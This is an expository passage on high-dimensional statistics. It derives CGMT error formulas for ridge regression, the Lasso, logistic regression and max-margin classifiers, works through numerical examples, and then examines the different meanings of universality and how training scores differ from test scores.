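Ridge regression is a convenient example for deriving an error formula from the CGMT, because its explicit solution allows an independent check. In the notation of Han and Shen, $m$ is the number of samples and $n$, which previously denoted the number of samples, is the number of features. The design matrix $X$ has independent Gaussian entries with mean zero and variance $1/m$, and the ratio $\delta=m/n$ stays fixed as both dimensions grow. The responses are $y=X\theta^\star+\varepsilon$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, and the mean squared coefficient $\|\theta^\star\|^2/n$ tends to a constant $\rho^2$. Ridge regression minimises $\tfrac12\|y-X\theta\|^2+\tfrac\lambda2\|\theta\|^2$.

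### Reducing ridge regression to two numbers

Let $w=\theta-\theta^\star$ and $X=G/\sqrt m$, where $G$ has standard Gaussian entries. Writing the squared loss through its conjugate and dividing by $m$ turns the objective into

$$\frac1m\max_u\Big\{\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\,u^\top Gw-u^\top\varepsilon-\tfrac12\|u\|^2\Big\}+\frac{\lambda}{2m}\|\theta^\star+w\|^2 .$$

Once we restrict both variables to large balls, this problem meets the conditions of the CGMT, so we can replace $u^\top Gw$ with $\|w\|g^\top u+\|u\|h^\top w$.

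The next step is to maximise over the direction of $u$. Fix its length at $\|u\|=\beta\sqrt m$. The direction matters only in the product of $u$ with the vector $\|w\|g/\sqrt m-\varepsilon$, which is largest when the two are parallel. The entries of that vector have variance $\sigma^2+\|w\|^2/m$, so for large $m$ its length is close to $\sqrt m$ times the square root of this variance. What remains is

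$$\beta\sqrt{\sigma^2+\frac{\|w\|^2}{m}}+\frac{\beta}{m}h^\top w-\frac{\beta^2}{2}+\frac{\lambda}{2m}\|\theta^\star+w\|^2 ,$$

with a single number $\beta\ge0$ in place of the $m$-dimensional vector $u$. This expression is convex in $w$ and concave in $\beta$, so the minimum over $w$ and the maximum over $\beta$ can change places.

The square root still ties the coordinates of $w$ together. The identity $\sqrt a=\min_{\tau>0}\{a/(2\tau)+\tau/2\}$, whose minimum lies at $\tau=\sqrt a$, separates them at the price of one more scalar. Since $h$ and $-h$ have the same distribution, the sign of $h$ is free, and the objective becomes

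$$\frac\beta2\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau}+\tau\Big)-\frac{\beta^2}{2}+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^n\Big\{\frac{\beta}{2\tau}w_j^2-\beta h_jw_j+\frac\lambda2(\theta^\star_j+w_j)^2\Big\}.$$

Each coordinate now has its own one-dimensional problem. In terms of the candidate coefficient $v=\theta^\star_j+w_j$, completing the square leaves $\frac{\beta}{2\tau}(v-\theta^\star_j-\tau h_j)^2+\frac\lambda2v^2$ to minimise, which is the problem in the definition of the proximal operator. The solution is

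$$v_j=\frac{\theta_j^\star+\tau h_j}{1+t},\qquad t=\frac{\lambda\tau}{\beta}.$$

In the auxiliary problem, the ridge estimate of each coefficient therefore behaves like a separate observation of that coefficient, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\tau$, divided by $1+t$. The number $t$ is called the effective threshold, though the name suits the Lasso better.

By the law of large numbers, the average of the $n$ minimum values converges, which leaves a deterministic problem in two variables:

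$$\max_{\beta\ge0}\min_{\tau\ge\sigma}\ \frac\beta2\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau}+\tau\Big)-\frac{\beta^2}{2}+\frac1\delta\Big[\frac{\lambda(\rho^2+\tau^2)}{2(1+\lambda\tau/\beta)}-\frac{\beta\tau}{2}\Big].$$

Setting the derivatives in $\tau$ and $\beta$ to zero gives the fixed-point equations,

$$\tau^2=\sigma^2+\frac1\delta\cdot\frac{t^2\rho^2+\tau^2}{(1+t)^2},\qquad \beta=\tau\Big(1-\frac{1}{\delta(1+t)}\Big).$$

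The fraction $(t^2\rho^2+\tau^2)/(1+t)^2$ is the mean squared difference between $v_j$ and $\theta_j^\star$. By the gap argument, it is also the limit of the actual error $\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|^2/n$. The penalty creates the gap, because the limiting objective is at least $\lambda\eta/(2\delta)$ above its minimum at any $w$ whose mean squared distance from the auxiliary minimiser is $\eta$. Rearranging the equation for $\tau^2$ shows that the limiting error per coordinate equals $\delta(\tau^2-\sigma^2)$.

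### Two samples per feature

Take $\delta=2$ and set $\sigma^2$, $\rho^2$ and $\lambda$ to 1. Dividing the equation for $\beta$ by $\tau$ removes $\tau$ altogether and leaves

$$\frac1t=1-\frac{1}{2(1+t)},\qquad\text{or}\qquad 2t^2-t-2=0 .$$

The positive solution is $t=(1+\sqrt{17})/4\approx1.281$. The other equation then gives $\tau^2\approx1.281$ as well, so the squared error per coordinate is $2\times0.281\approx0.562$, or exactly $(\sqrt{17}-3)/2$.

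Unpenalised least squares has $t=0$, so the equation for $\tau^2$ becomes $\tau^2=1+\tau^2/2$, which gives $\tau^2=2$ and an error of 2 per coordinate. Since the features have variance $1/m$, an error of 2 in each of $m/2$ coordinates gives an excess prediction error of 1. This agrees with the direct calculation for least squares with two samples per feature.

The test error is $\sigma^2+\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|^2/m$, which tends to $\tau^2$. The maximising $u$ is the negative of the residual vector, so $\beta^2$ is the limit of the mean squared training residual. Changing only the penalty gives the following limits.

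| Penalty $\lambda$ | Squared error per coordinate | Training error, $\beta^2$ | Test error, $\tau^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.17 | 0.52 | 1.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.37 |

The penalty $\lambda=1$ minimises the error. As a function of $t$, the error is $2(1+t^2)/(2(1+t)^2-1)$, and its derivative is zero exactly when $2t^2-t-2=0$. For general noise and signal, the best penalty is $\sigma^2/\rho^2$.

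Random matrix theory confirms the number. The explicit solution is

$$\hat\theta-\theta^\star=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}(X^\top\varepsilon-\lambda\theta^\star).$$

When $\lambda$, $\sigma^2$ and $\rho^2$ are all 1, the error per coordinate, averaged over the noise and over a signal with independent mean-zero coordinates, is $\operatorname{tr}[(X^\top X+I)^{-1}]/n$. The Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues of such matrices, implies that the limit $e$ of this error satisfies $e^2+3e-2=0$. The positive root is again $(\sqrt{17}-3)/2$.

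The CGMT calculation yields more than this trace. In the sense of averages over coordinates, the fitted coefficients behave like $(\theta^\star_j+\tau Z_j)/(1+t)$ with independent standard Gaussian $Z_j$. The direction of the maximising $u$ likewise describes the residuals, which Han and Shen write as

$$\frac\beta\tau\Big(\varepsilon_i+\sqrt{\tau^2-\sigma^2}\,Z_i\Big).$$

In the example this is $0.78\,(\varepsilon_i+0.53\,Z_i)$. Fitting the model thus shrinks the noise in each residual and adds an independent Gaussian error from the other samples.

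### The Lasso equations

For the Lasso the derivation barely changes. The penalty enters only in the one-dimensional problems, where $\lambda|v|$ replaces $\tfrac\lambda2v^2$. Division by $1+t$ then gives way to soft-thresholding,

$$\eta(x;t)=\operatorname{sign}(x)\max(|x|-t,0).$$

Let $\Theta$ be a coefficient drawn at random from the entries of $\theta^\star$, and let $Z$ be an independent standard Gaussian variable. The fixed-point equations are

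$$\begin{aligned}
\tau^2&=\sigma^2+\frac1\delta\,\mathbb E\big[(\eta(\Theta+\tau Z;t)-\Theta)^2\big],\\
\beta&=\tau\Big(1-\frac1\delta\,\mathbb P(|\Theta+\tau Z|>t)\Big),\qquad t=\frac{\lambda\tau}{\beta}.
\end{aligned}$$

The probability in the equation for $\beta$ is the limiting share of non-zero coefficients in the fit. It replaces $1/(1+t)$ because it is the average slope of the soft-thresholding function, just as $1/(1+t)$ is the slope of ridge shrinkage.

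Ridge regression's error depends on the signal only through its mean square. For the Lasso the whole distribution of $\Theta$ matters. Keep $\delta=2$ and $\sigma^2=\lambda=1$, and compare two signals with mean square 1. In the sparse signal, nine coefficients in ten are zero and the rest equal $\pm\sqrt{10}$. In the dense signal every coefficient is $\pm1$. Solving the equations numerically gives these squared errors per coordinate:

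| Signal | Ridge regression | Lasso |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.562 | 0.381 |
| Dense | 0.562 | 0.818 |

For the sparse signal, the threshold is about 1.20, and the Lasso keeps about 34 per cent of the coefficients, including many whose true value is zero. Most of its error still comes from the large coefficients, which soft-thresholding shrinks towards zero by the full threshold.

A formula of this kind is useful only if the equations have exactly one solution. Miolane and Montanari (2018) prove that they do in *The distribution of the Lasso*. In part of the proof, they fix the ratio $\alpha=t/\tau$ and treat the right-hand side of the equation for $\tau^2$ as a function of $\tau^2$. This function is concave and starts at $\sigma^2>0$, so it crosses the diagonal exactly once if its slope eventually falls below 1. The slope condition holds for every $\alpha>0$ when there are at least as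 many samples as features. With fewer samples, $\alpha$ must exceed a minimum that depends on $\delta$.

### The Lasso as soft-thresholding

The main theorem of Miolane and Montanari concerns all the coordinates at once. Consider the $n$ pairs $(\hat\theta_j,\theta_j^\star)$ as a cloud of points in the plane. For Gaussian noise and design, the distribution of this cloud is close to that of

$$\big(\eta(\Theta+\tau Z;t),\,\Theta\big),$$

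with a probability of deviation that decays exponentially in the dimension, up to polynomial factors. They measure closeness in Wasserstein distance, which is small if one can pair the points of the two distributions so that the mean squared distance within pairs is small. The error of the Lasso, its false discoveries and the size of its bias thus all follow from a problem in which each coefficient has its own noisy observation.

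The Lasso objective is convex but not strongly convex, so the penalty does not supply a gap as it did for ridge regression. Miolane and Montanari get the gap by showing that the auxiliary objective is strongly convex near its minimiser. The same property lets them treat an interval of penalties together. Earlier results, derived by analysing a message-passing algorithm, held only for a fixed $\lambda$, so they did not cover a penalty chosen from the data.

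The uniformity in the signal is weaker. The deviation probability is small for every $\theta^\star$ in a suitable set, but no bound can hold for all signals at once on one data set, because an adversary who saw the design matrix could increase the error by placing the non-zero coefficients on nearly dependent columns.

The equations also lead to a practical estimate of the test error, even though $\theta^\star$ and $\sigma$ are unknown. The equation for $\beta$ connects $\tau$ to the training residual and the share of non-zero coefficients, both of which a user can observe. Solving it for $\tau$ gives

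$$\hat\tau=\frac{\sqrt m\,\|y-X\hat\theta\|}{m-\|\hat\theta\|_0},$$

where $\|\hat\theta\|_0$ counts the non-zero coefficients. Minimising $\hat\tau$ over $\lambda$ then gives almost the smallest possible estimation error. In simulations with 8,000 features, of which a tenth had non-zero coefficients, this rule and two other data-driven rules had errors two to three times smaller than the standard theoretical choice $\lambda=\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ over a broad range of sample sizes.

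Lecué and Shang (2026), in *Sharp convergence rate of the estimation error of LASSO*, object that predicting the error in this way does not explain it. The equations have no known closed-form solution, so a user must solve them numerically to see how the error varies with the signal, the penalty or the sample size. The theory also requires $\lambda$ to stay of constant order, which excludes penalties that grow with $\log n$. Lecué and Shang instead give an explicit expression that matches the error up to constant factors. For uncorrelated features, however, their theorems require at least a hundred times as many features as samples and leave the constants unspecified. The theorems therefore cannot be used to choose between ridge regression and the Lasso at two samples per feature, whereas the fixed-point equations can.

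### Logistic regression

Class labels depend on the design matrix through $x_i^\top\theta^\star$, so the CGMT does not apply directly.

Salehi, Abbasi and Hassibi (2019), in *The Impact of Regularization on High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, remove the difficulty by splitting each feature vector. They use independent Gaussian features with variance $1/n$, so that $x_i^\top\theta^\star$ has variance $\kappa^2=\|\theta^\star\|^2/n$. Write a candidate as $\theta=a\theta^\star+\theta_\perp$, where $\theta_\perp$ is orthogonal to $\theta^\star$ and has length $s\sqrt n$. Then

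$$x_i^\top\theta=\kappa a\,q_i+x_i^\top\theta_\perp,\qquad q_i=\frac{x_i^\top\theta^\star}{\kappa}.$$

The variable $q_i$ is standard Gaussian, and the label depends on the features only through $q_i$. Because components of an isotropic Gaussian vector in orthogonal directions are independent, the part of the design matrix orthogonal to $\theta^\star$ is still Gaussian and is independent of all the labels. The theorem applies to this part, while the $q_i$ and the labels enter the function $\psi$ along with the noise.

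From there the calculation resembles the one for ridge regression. A variable $v_i$ stands for each prediction, and $u$ enforces the constraint $v=X\theta$. After the exchange, $\kappa aq_i+sg_i$ replaces the prediction $x_i^\top\theta$, with $g_i$ a fresh standard Gaussian variable. The best direction for $u$ is again parallel to the vector that multiplies it. A ridge penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2n}\|\theta\|^2$ added to the average loss equals $\frac\lambda2(\kappa^2a^2+s^2)$. This does not depend on the direction of $\theta_\perp$, so at the minimum $\theta_\perp$ points opposite to the component of $h$ orthogonal to $\theta^\star$. Minimising over $v$ produces the Moreau envelope of the logistic loss.

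To write the result, let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be independent standard Gaussians, and let $Y=\pm1$ be a label that equals $+1$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-\kappa Z_1})$. Define

$$S=\kappa aZ_1+sZ_2,\qquad P=\operatorname{prox}_{\ell_Y}(S;\gamma),\qquad \ell_Y(v)=\log(1+e^{-Yv}).$$

In this form the equations of Salehi and colleagues for the three unknowns $a$, $s$ and $\gamma$ are

$$\mathbb E\big[(S-P)^2\big]=\frac{s^2}{\delta},\qquad \mathbb E\big[(P-S)Z_1\big]=\lambda\gamma\kappa a,\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\frac{\partial P}{\partial S}\Big]=1-\frac1\delta+\lambda\gamma .$$

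The variable $S$ has the limiting distribution of the score on a fresh sample, so the classification error tends to $\mathbb P(YS<0)$. The score on a training sample behaves like $P$, because fitting moves it in the direction that lowers the loss on that sample. Each coefficient $\hat\theta_j$ behaves like $a\theta_j^\star+sZ$. The estimate is biased unless $a=1$, and dividing it by $a$ removes the bias and leaves a mean squared error of $s^2/a^2$. Setting $\lambda=0$ recovers the equations Sur and Candès found for unpenalised logistic regression.

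For other separable penalties, the direction of $\theta_\perp$ matters. The Lasso penalty, for example, favours directions with many zeros. Accounting for the direction requires three more scalars and brings the system to six equations. The fitted coefficients then behave like the penalty's proximal operator applied to a scaled signal plus Gaussian noise. The derivation exchanges minima and maxima in an auxiliary problem that is not convex-concave. Salehi and colleagues rely on the 2016 analysis of Thrampoulidis and colleagues to justify this exchange in the limit, and they also assume in their general theorem that the six equations have a unique solution. Averages over 100 simulated data sets with 250 features agree closely with the predictions for both ridge and Lasso penalties.

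### Maximum-margin classifiers

Some data sets allow a linear classifier to label every training sample correctly. Unpenalised logistic regression then has no minimiser, because scaling up a separating vector always lowers the loss. Gradient descent on the logistic loss still converges in direction, to the classifier that maximises the margin

$$\min_i\,y_ix_i^\top\theta\quad\text{over}\quad\|\theta\|=1.$$

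*The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers* (Montanari, Ruan and colleagues, 2019) derives the limits of the margin and the test error for Gaussian features.

The margin problem has constraints in place of a loss, so the first task is to find out whether any vector satisfies them. Take isotropic features with variance 1 and $\|\theta^\star\|=1$. A margin of at least $c>0$ is possible exactly when

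$$\min_{\|\theta\|\le1}\ \max_{u\ge0,\ \|u\|\le1}\ \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m u_i\big(c-y_ix_i^\top\theta\big)$$

equals zero, because a suitable $u$ makes the sum positive whenever some sample falls short of $c$. Both sets are compact and convex and the objective is linear in each variable, so no truncation is necessary. Splitting the features along $\theta^\star$, as in logistic regression, and optimising over directions leaves the component $a$ of $\theta$ along $\theta^\star$ and the length $s$ of the rest. The limit is zero if and only if some pair with $a^2+s^2\le1$ and $s\ge0$ satisfies

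$$F_c(a,s)\le\frac{s}{\sqrt\delta},\qquad F_c(a,s)=\Big(\mathbb E\big[(c-aYZ_1-sZ_2)_+^2\big]\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $(x)_+$ means $\max(x,0)$. When the data are separable, the limiting margin is the largest $c$ for which such a pair exists.

Purely random labels provide a test case. The product $YZ_1$ is then standard Gaussian, and at $c=0$ the best choice is $a=0$. The condition becomes $\tfrac12\le n/m$, so separation becomes possible at one feature for every two samples, in agreement with a classical result of Cover. With as many features as samples, the limiting margin solves

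$$\mathbb E[(c-Z_2)_+^2]=1,$$

which gives $c\approx0.47$ although the labels carry no information. Labels that do depend on the features are easier to separate, and the threshold falls below one half.

*A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) gave a general result for using the CGMT to determine whether an optimisation problem has a feasible point. Earlier applications had assumed that one existed.

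At the limiting margin, the optimal pair $(a,s)$ also determines the test error, $\mathbb P(Y(aZ_1+sZ_2)\le0)$, if the pair is unique. For general covariances, Montanari and colleagues found uniqueness hard to prove directly from the equations, so they constructed an infinite-dimensional convex problem with the same equations as its optimality conditions and used its convexity. In their simulations, the limits were already accurate with a few hundred samples and features.

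### Correlated features

The derivations so far assumed uncorrelated features. If the features of a sample have a known covariance $\Sigma$, up to the usual factor $1/m$, then $x_i=\Sigma^{1/2}z_i$ with an isotropic Gaussian vector $z_i$. Predictions satisfy

$$x_i^\top\theta=z_i^\top b,\qquad b=\Sigma^{1/2}\theta .$$

This change of variables, called whitening, restores the setting of the theorem. It is used only in the analysis, and the user still fits the original model. Whitening leaves the loss unchanged and turns the excess prediction error into the squared distance $\|\hat b-b^\star\|^2/m$. Without a penalty, nothing else changes, which is why the test error of least squares did not depend on the covariance.

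A penalty $r(\theta)$, however, becomes $r(\Sigma^{-1/2}b)$. For ridge regression this is $\tfrac\lambda2b^\top\Sigma^{-1}b$. An isotropic Gaussian matrix keeps its distribution under rotations, so one may use the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ as coordinates. If $d_j$ are the eigenvalues, coordinate $j$ has its own penalty $\lambda/d_j$, and the fitted coordinate behaves like

$$\hat b_j\approx\frac{d_j}{d_j+t}\,(b_j^\star+\tau Z_j),\qquad\text{where}\qquad \lambda=t\Big(1-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^n\frac{d_j}{d_j+t}\Big).$$

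With $\delta=2$ and $\lambda=1$ as before, if half the eigenvalues are 1.8 and half are 0.2, then $t\approx1.23$. Ridge regression keeps about 60 per cent of the noisy coordinate in the high-variance directions and 14 per cent in the others, compared with 44 per cent in every direction when the features are uncorrelated. The error now depends on how the signal is spread over the eigenvectors, which is why Montanari and colleagues assume that the eigenvalues and the signal's components along the eigenvectors have a joint limiting distribution, with eigenvalues bounded away from zero and infinity. In their problem, whitening turns the constraint set $\|\theta\|\le1$ into an ellipsoid.

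Whitening affects the Lasso penalty differently because the penalty depends on the choice of coordinates. If $\Sigma$ is diagonal, whitening only gives each coordinate its own threshold. Otherwise $\|\Sigma^{-1/2}b\|_1$ mixes the coordinates, and an $n$-dimensional proximal operator replaces soft-thresholding. Liang and Sur had the same problem with boosting, which maximises a margin under an $\ell_1$ constraint. They began with diagonal covariances and needed an additional uniform argument to allow a finite number of correlated directions. Miolane and Montanari simulated the Lasso on a design with correlated neighbouring features, which their theorem does not cover. Their estimate of the error was no longer consistent, but its minimum was at roughly the same $\lambda$ as for uncorrelated features.

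## What it means for a result to be universal

The error formulas derived so far hold for Gaussian features. Extending them to other data requires a universality theorem, which compares the primary problem for the actual data with the primary problem for a Gaussian surrogate, meaning Gaussian features with the same mean and covariance. The CGMT compares this Gaussian primary problem with the auxiliary problem, which is also Gaussian.

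Neither theorem is a special case of the other. Saeed and Montanari give conditions under which the minimum training loss converges to a constant $\rho$ for the actual data if and only if it converges to $\rho$ for the surrogate. Their theorem does not determine $\rho$, or even whether a limit exists. The CGMT can determine $\rho$, but only for the surrogate. Saeed and Montanari's theorem also applies to non-convex losses, while the two-sided CGMT does not.

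Universality also explains where the Gaussian noise in the formulas comes from. In the CGMT analysis of the Lasso, each coefficient appears with noise $\tau Z$. Han and Shen find the same noise when the design matrix has independent non-Gaussian entries. They conclude that it arises from the accumulation of many small errors, as in the central limit theorem, rather than from the Gaussian design.

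### Four claims under one name

From here on, $n$ again denotes the number of samples and $p$ the number of features. Features have variance of order 1, and parameter vectors have bounded length. Researchers use the word "universality" for at least four claims:

- The minimum training loss has the same limit for the actual data and for the surrogate.
- The test error has the same limit for both (performance universality).
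- The test score $x_0^\top\hat\theta$ is Gaussian in the limit (score universality).
- The fitted vector $\hat\theta$ is itself asymptotically Gaussian, in the sense that its projections onto fixed directions are (minimiser universality).

The names in brackets come from Yaakoubi and colleagues. The first two claims are about agreement with the surrogate, and the last two are about the shape of a distribution.

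Equal training losses do not imply equal test errors. Unpenalised least squares with $p>n$ has a minimum training loss of zero for almost any feature distribution, but the test error depends on which of the infinitely many minimisers one picks. Saeed and Montanari therefore add conditions for the test error. One sufficient set of conditions is a convex loss, a strongly convex penalty, and convergence of both the training loss and the test error in the Gaussian problem. Another is that, in the Gaussian problem, any vector whose test error is far from the limit has a training loss clearly above the minimum. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025), which compares neural network features with a conditionally Gaussian model, also proves universality of the training error first and then adds conditions for the test error.

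Yaakoubi and colleagues point out that, for ridge regression, performance universality does not require a Gaussian score. Suppose the features are independent coin flips $\pm1$, there are two samples per feature, the noise variance is 1, and the only nonzero coefficient is $\theta^\star_1=1/\sqrt2$. Adding the penalty $\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$ to the average loss $\tfrac12(y_i-x_i^\top\theta)^2$ gives the earlier ridge example with $\lambda=1$ in a different scaling, so the limiting test error is again 1.28. The fitted first coefficient is about 0.31, and the squares of the others sum to about 0.12. On a fresh sample, the first feature contributes $+0.31$ or $-0.31$ with equal probability, and the rest contribute nearly Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.35. The score is therefore nearly an equal mixture of two Gaussians, whereas Gaussian features would give a single Gaussian with the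 same variance. The squared test error has the same limit in both cases because it depends on $\hat\theta$ only through the excess prediction error, a quadratic form whose limit is the same by random matrix theory.

The example also shows why a Gaussian minimiser does not guarantee a Gaussian score. Even if every coefficient fluctuates around its mean like a Gaussian, the mean of $\hat\theta$ points along the first feature, which takes only two values. The projection of a fresh feature vector onto the mean of $\hat\theta$ must also be Gaussian.

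The Lasso shows that the converse also fails. Many of its coefficients are exactly zero, so a single coefficient is not Gaussian. If no coefficient dominates and the features are independent, the score is still close to Gaussian because it sums many small terms. Han and Shen prove that the Lasso coefficients follow the same soft-thresholded law for independent non-Gaussian entries as for Gaussian ones. This law is not Gaussian, but it is universal in the sense that it agrees with the surrogate.

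A Gaussian score gives performance universality only if its mean, its variance and its joint distribution with the response match those for the surrogate.

Yaakoubi and colleagues take minimiser universality as an assumption. Louart (2026), in *A Central Limit Theorem for Regularized M-Estimators*, proves it for projections $u^\top\hat\theta$ onto fixed directions whose variance is of order $1/n$. The theorem requires a strongly convex quadratic penalty and a smooth loss whose second derivative stays above a positive constant, which excludes the absolute, Huber and logistic losses. The feature vectors must be independent and satisfy a Poincaré inequality,

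$$\operatorname{Var}f(x_i)\le C\,\mathbb E\|\nabla f(x_i)\|^2\quad\text{for all smooth } f.$$

Coin flips violate this inequality because a smooth function can equal $-1$ near $-1$ and $+1$ near $+1$, which gives it variance 1 but zero gradient wherever the data lie. Louart bounds the distance to the normal distribution by a multiple of $(\log n)^{13}/\sqrt n$. Since $(\log n)^{13}$ exceeds $\sqrt n$ until $n$ passes $10^{54}$, the theorem establishes the limit but gives little information about accuracy at realistic sample sizes.

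### The domain of Gaussianity

In the ridge example the score was not Gaussian because one coefficient dominated. Saeed and Montanari turn the absence of such problems into a definition. A sequence of symmetric convex sets $\mathcal S_p\subset\mathbb R^p$ is a domain of Gaussianity for the random vector $x$ if there are Gaussian vectors $g$ such that, for every bounded Lipschitz function $\varphi$,

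$$\lim_{p\to\infty}\ \sup_{\theta\in\mathcal S_p}\big|\mathbb E\,\varphi(\theta^\top x)-\mathbb E\,\varphi(\theta^\top g)\big|=0 .$$

A Lipschitz function has a bounded slope. The supremum makes the approximation uniform, so one error bound must cover all vectors in the set.

For features with independent, identically distributed entries of mean zero and variance one, the following sets qualify:

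$$\mathcal S_p=\big\{\theta:\ \|\theta\|_2\le C,\ \max_j|\theta_j|\le\alpha_p\big\},\qquad \alpha_p\to0 .$$

This follows from Lindeberg's central limit theorem, which covers sums of independent terms of unequal size. It requires that large individual terms contribute a vanishing share of the variance. For the sum $\theta^\top x=\sum_j\theta_jx_j$, this means that for every $\eta>0$

$$\sum_{j=1}^p\mathbb E\big[\theta_j^2x_j^2\,\mathbf 1\{|\theta_jx_j|>\eta\}\big]\to0 .$$

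Since $|\theta_j|\le\alpha_p$, a term can exceed $\eta$ only if $|x_j|>\eta/\alpha_p$. The sum is therefore at most

$$C^2\,\mathbb E\big[x_1^2\,\mathbf 1\{|x_1|>\eta/\alpha_p\}\big],$$

which tends to zero because $x_1$ has finite variance and the threshold $\eta/\alpha_p$ grows without bound. For coin flips it is exactly zero once $\alpha_p<\eta$.

Suppose the convergence were not uniform. Then, for infinitely many $p$, there would be vectors $\theta_p\in\mathcal S_p$ whose projections stay at least a fixed distance from Gaussian. Their lengths converge along a subsequence. If the limit is positive, the projections become Gaussian by Lindeberg's theorem. If it is zero, the projections and their Gaussian counterparts both tend to zero. Both cases contradict the choice of $\theta_p$.

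A vector with all entries equal to $1/\sqrt p$ belongs to such a set, but the fitted vector in the ridge example does not, because its first coefficient stays at 0.31 as $p$ grows. For correlated features $x=\Sigma^{1/2}\bar x$, where $\bar x$ has independent entries, the bound on the largest coordinate applies to $\Sigma^{1/2}\theta$, since $\theta^\top x=(\Sigma^{1/2}\theta)^\top\bar x$. Other kinds of dependence have different domains, and a small largest coordinate may not be enough.

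The training-loss theorem of Saeed and Montanari assumes minimisation over a compact subset of the domain. The true vector $\theta^\star$ must also lie in the domain, because the responses depend on $x_i^\top\theta^\star$. The remaining assumptions are that the projections are subgaussian and that the loss and penalty satisfy mild continuity and growth conditions.

Yaakoubi and colleagues object that the domain condition effectively assumes score universality. A fresh feature vector is independent of $\hat\theta$, so its score is nearly Gaussian whenever $\hat\theta$ lies in the domain. The objection is fair, and the ridge example shows that performance universality can hold without the condition. For a general loss, however, there is no quadratic form to replace the condition.

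### A tempting short proof

The definition cannot be applied to the fitted vector $\hat\theta$ to show that the average training losses agree for both kinds of data. It concerns projections onto a fixed $\theta$ in the domain, whereas $\hat\theta$ lies in the domain but depends on $x_i$. The training scores $x_i^\top\hat\theta$ are generally not Gaussian even when the features are, so no refinement can fix an argument that treats them as nearly Gaussian. Saeed and Montanari present this argument in order to refute it.

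As in logistic regression, they behave like a proximal operator applied to a Gaussian, and a leave-one-out argument shows why. Let $\hat\theta_{(i)}$ be the fit without sample $i$. Its score $s_i=x_i^\top\hat\theta_{(i)}$ is a true test score, so it is Gaussian for the surrogate. Multiply the objective by $n$, and approximate the part that does not involve sample $i$ by a quadratic function around its minimiser $\hat\theta_{(i)}$, with Hessian $H$. Moving the prediction for sample $i$ from $s_i$ to $v$ then raises this part by at least

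$$\frac{(v-s_i)^2}{2c},\qquad c=x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i .$$

Putting the sample back adds its own loss $\ell(y_i,v)$. The new prediction minimises the sum of the two terms, so

$$x_i^\top\hat\theta\approx\operatorname{prox}_{\ell(y_i,\cdot)}(s_i;c).$$

*Asymptotic behavior of unregularized and ridge-regularized high-dimensional robust regression estimators* (2013) makes this approximation rigorous for robust regression. The Hessian is of order $n$ and $\|x_i\|^2$ is of order $p$, so $c$ is of order $p/n$. When $p/n\to0$, the proximal operator leaves the score unchanged, so training scores behave like test scores. In the proportional regime, the operator still shifts the training scores.

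Asgari, Montanari and Saeed (2025), in *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension*, prove the corresponding limit for Gaussian features, convex losses and ridge penalties, under regularity conditions. The empirical distribution of all the training scores converges to the distribution of a proximal operator applied to a Gaussian random variable.

Bellec and Shen (2021), in *Derivatives and residual distribution of regularized M-estimators with application to adaptive tuning*, describe a single residual $r_i=y_i-x_i^\top\hat\theta$ in the linear model. Write the loss as a function of the residual, with derivative $\psi$, and let $\alpha^2$ be the excess prediction error. Then

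$$r_i+c\,\psi(r_i)\approx\varepsilon_i+\alpha Z_i ,$$

with $Z_i$ standard Gaussian. The right-hand side has the distribution of a residual on a fresh sample, and the equation says that $r_i$ is its image under the proximal operator of the loss. Their proof requires Gaussian features, a smooth loss and a strongly convex penalty. The relation has a practical use, because a user can compute $c$ from the data and undo the shift. The average of $(r_i+c\,\psi(r_i))^2$ then estimates the test error without knowledge of the noise distribution or the feature covariance. For the squared loss it reduces to the estimate $\hat\tau^2$ given earlier for the Lasso.

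Under the absolute loss, the training residuals can be far from Gaussian. The proximal operator is soft-thresholding. With no penalty, two samples per feature, and Gaussian noise of variance 1, solving the two scalar equations for $\alpha$ and $c$ in *Asymptotic normality of robust $M$-estimators with convex penalty* gives $\alpha^2\approx1.49$ and $c\approx1.06$. A fresh residual is then Gaussian with variance 2.49, and its average absolute value is 1.26. Fitting moves each training residual towards zero by up to 1.06, which leaves half of them exactly zero. Their average absolute value, which is the training loss, is only 0.47, whereas the short proof would have given 1.26. The one half can be checked geometrically, since a fit with $p$ free coefficients passes exactly through $p$ of the $2p$ observations.

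With the squared loss, the proximal operator is linear, so Gaussian noise gives Gaussian training residuals. Even then, the short proof gives the wrong variance. In the earlier least-squares example, it gives 2 instead of 0.5.

### Universality without uniform convergence

Universality compares two distributions, while uniform convergence of the empirical risk, the classical guarantee that training and expected loss agree for all parameter vectors at once, concerns only one. Universality can therefore hold even when training and expected loss differ. In the absolute-loss example, it would mean that non-Gaussian features also give a loss of 0.47 on the training data and 1.26 on fresh data.

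A formula of Asgari and colleagues quantifies the gap for Gaussian features. In the absolute-loss example, consider all parameter vectors with excess prediction error $K^2$. Their expected loss is $\mathbb E|\varepsilon+KZ|$, but the smallest training loss among them tends to

$$\inf_U\ \mathbb E|\varepsilon+KZ+U|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E[U^2]\le K^2\,\frac pn .$$

The random variable $U$, which may depend on $\varepsilon$ and $Z$, represents the shift that fitting applies to the training residuals. At the solution, $K^2=1.49$ and the mean squared shift is 0.74, the largest value the constraint allows. As $n/p$ grows, $U$ shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{p/n}$, which recovers the classical rate of uniform convergence.

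Uniform convergence does not imply universality. With a single feature and a growing sample, the training loss converges to the expected loss uniformly over bounded intervals under mild conditions, but the expected loss usually depends on the whole distribution of the feature.

Saeed and Montanari illustrate the difference in simulations with 200 samples, averaged over 100 repetitions. They fitted a non-convex model to two kinds of neural network features and to Gaussian features with the same covariance. The training error was far from the test error, but each was close to its value for the Gaussian features.

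## How Gaussian entries are swapped in

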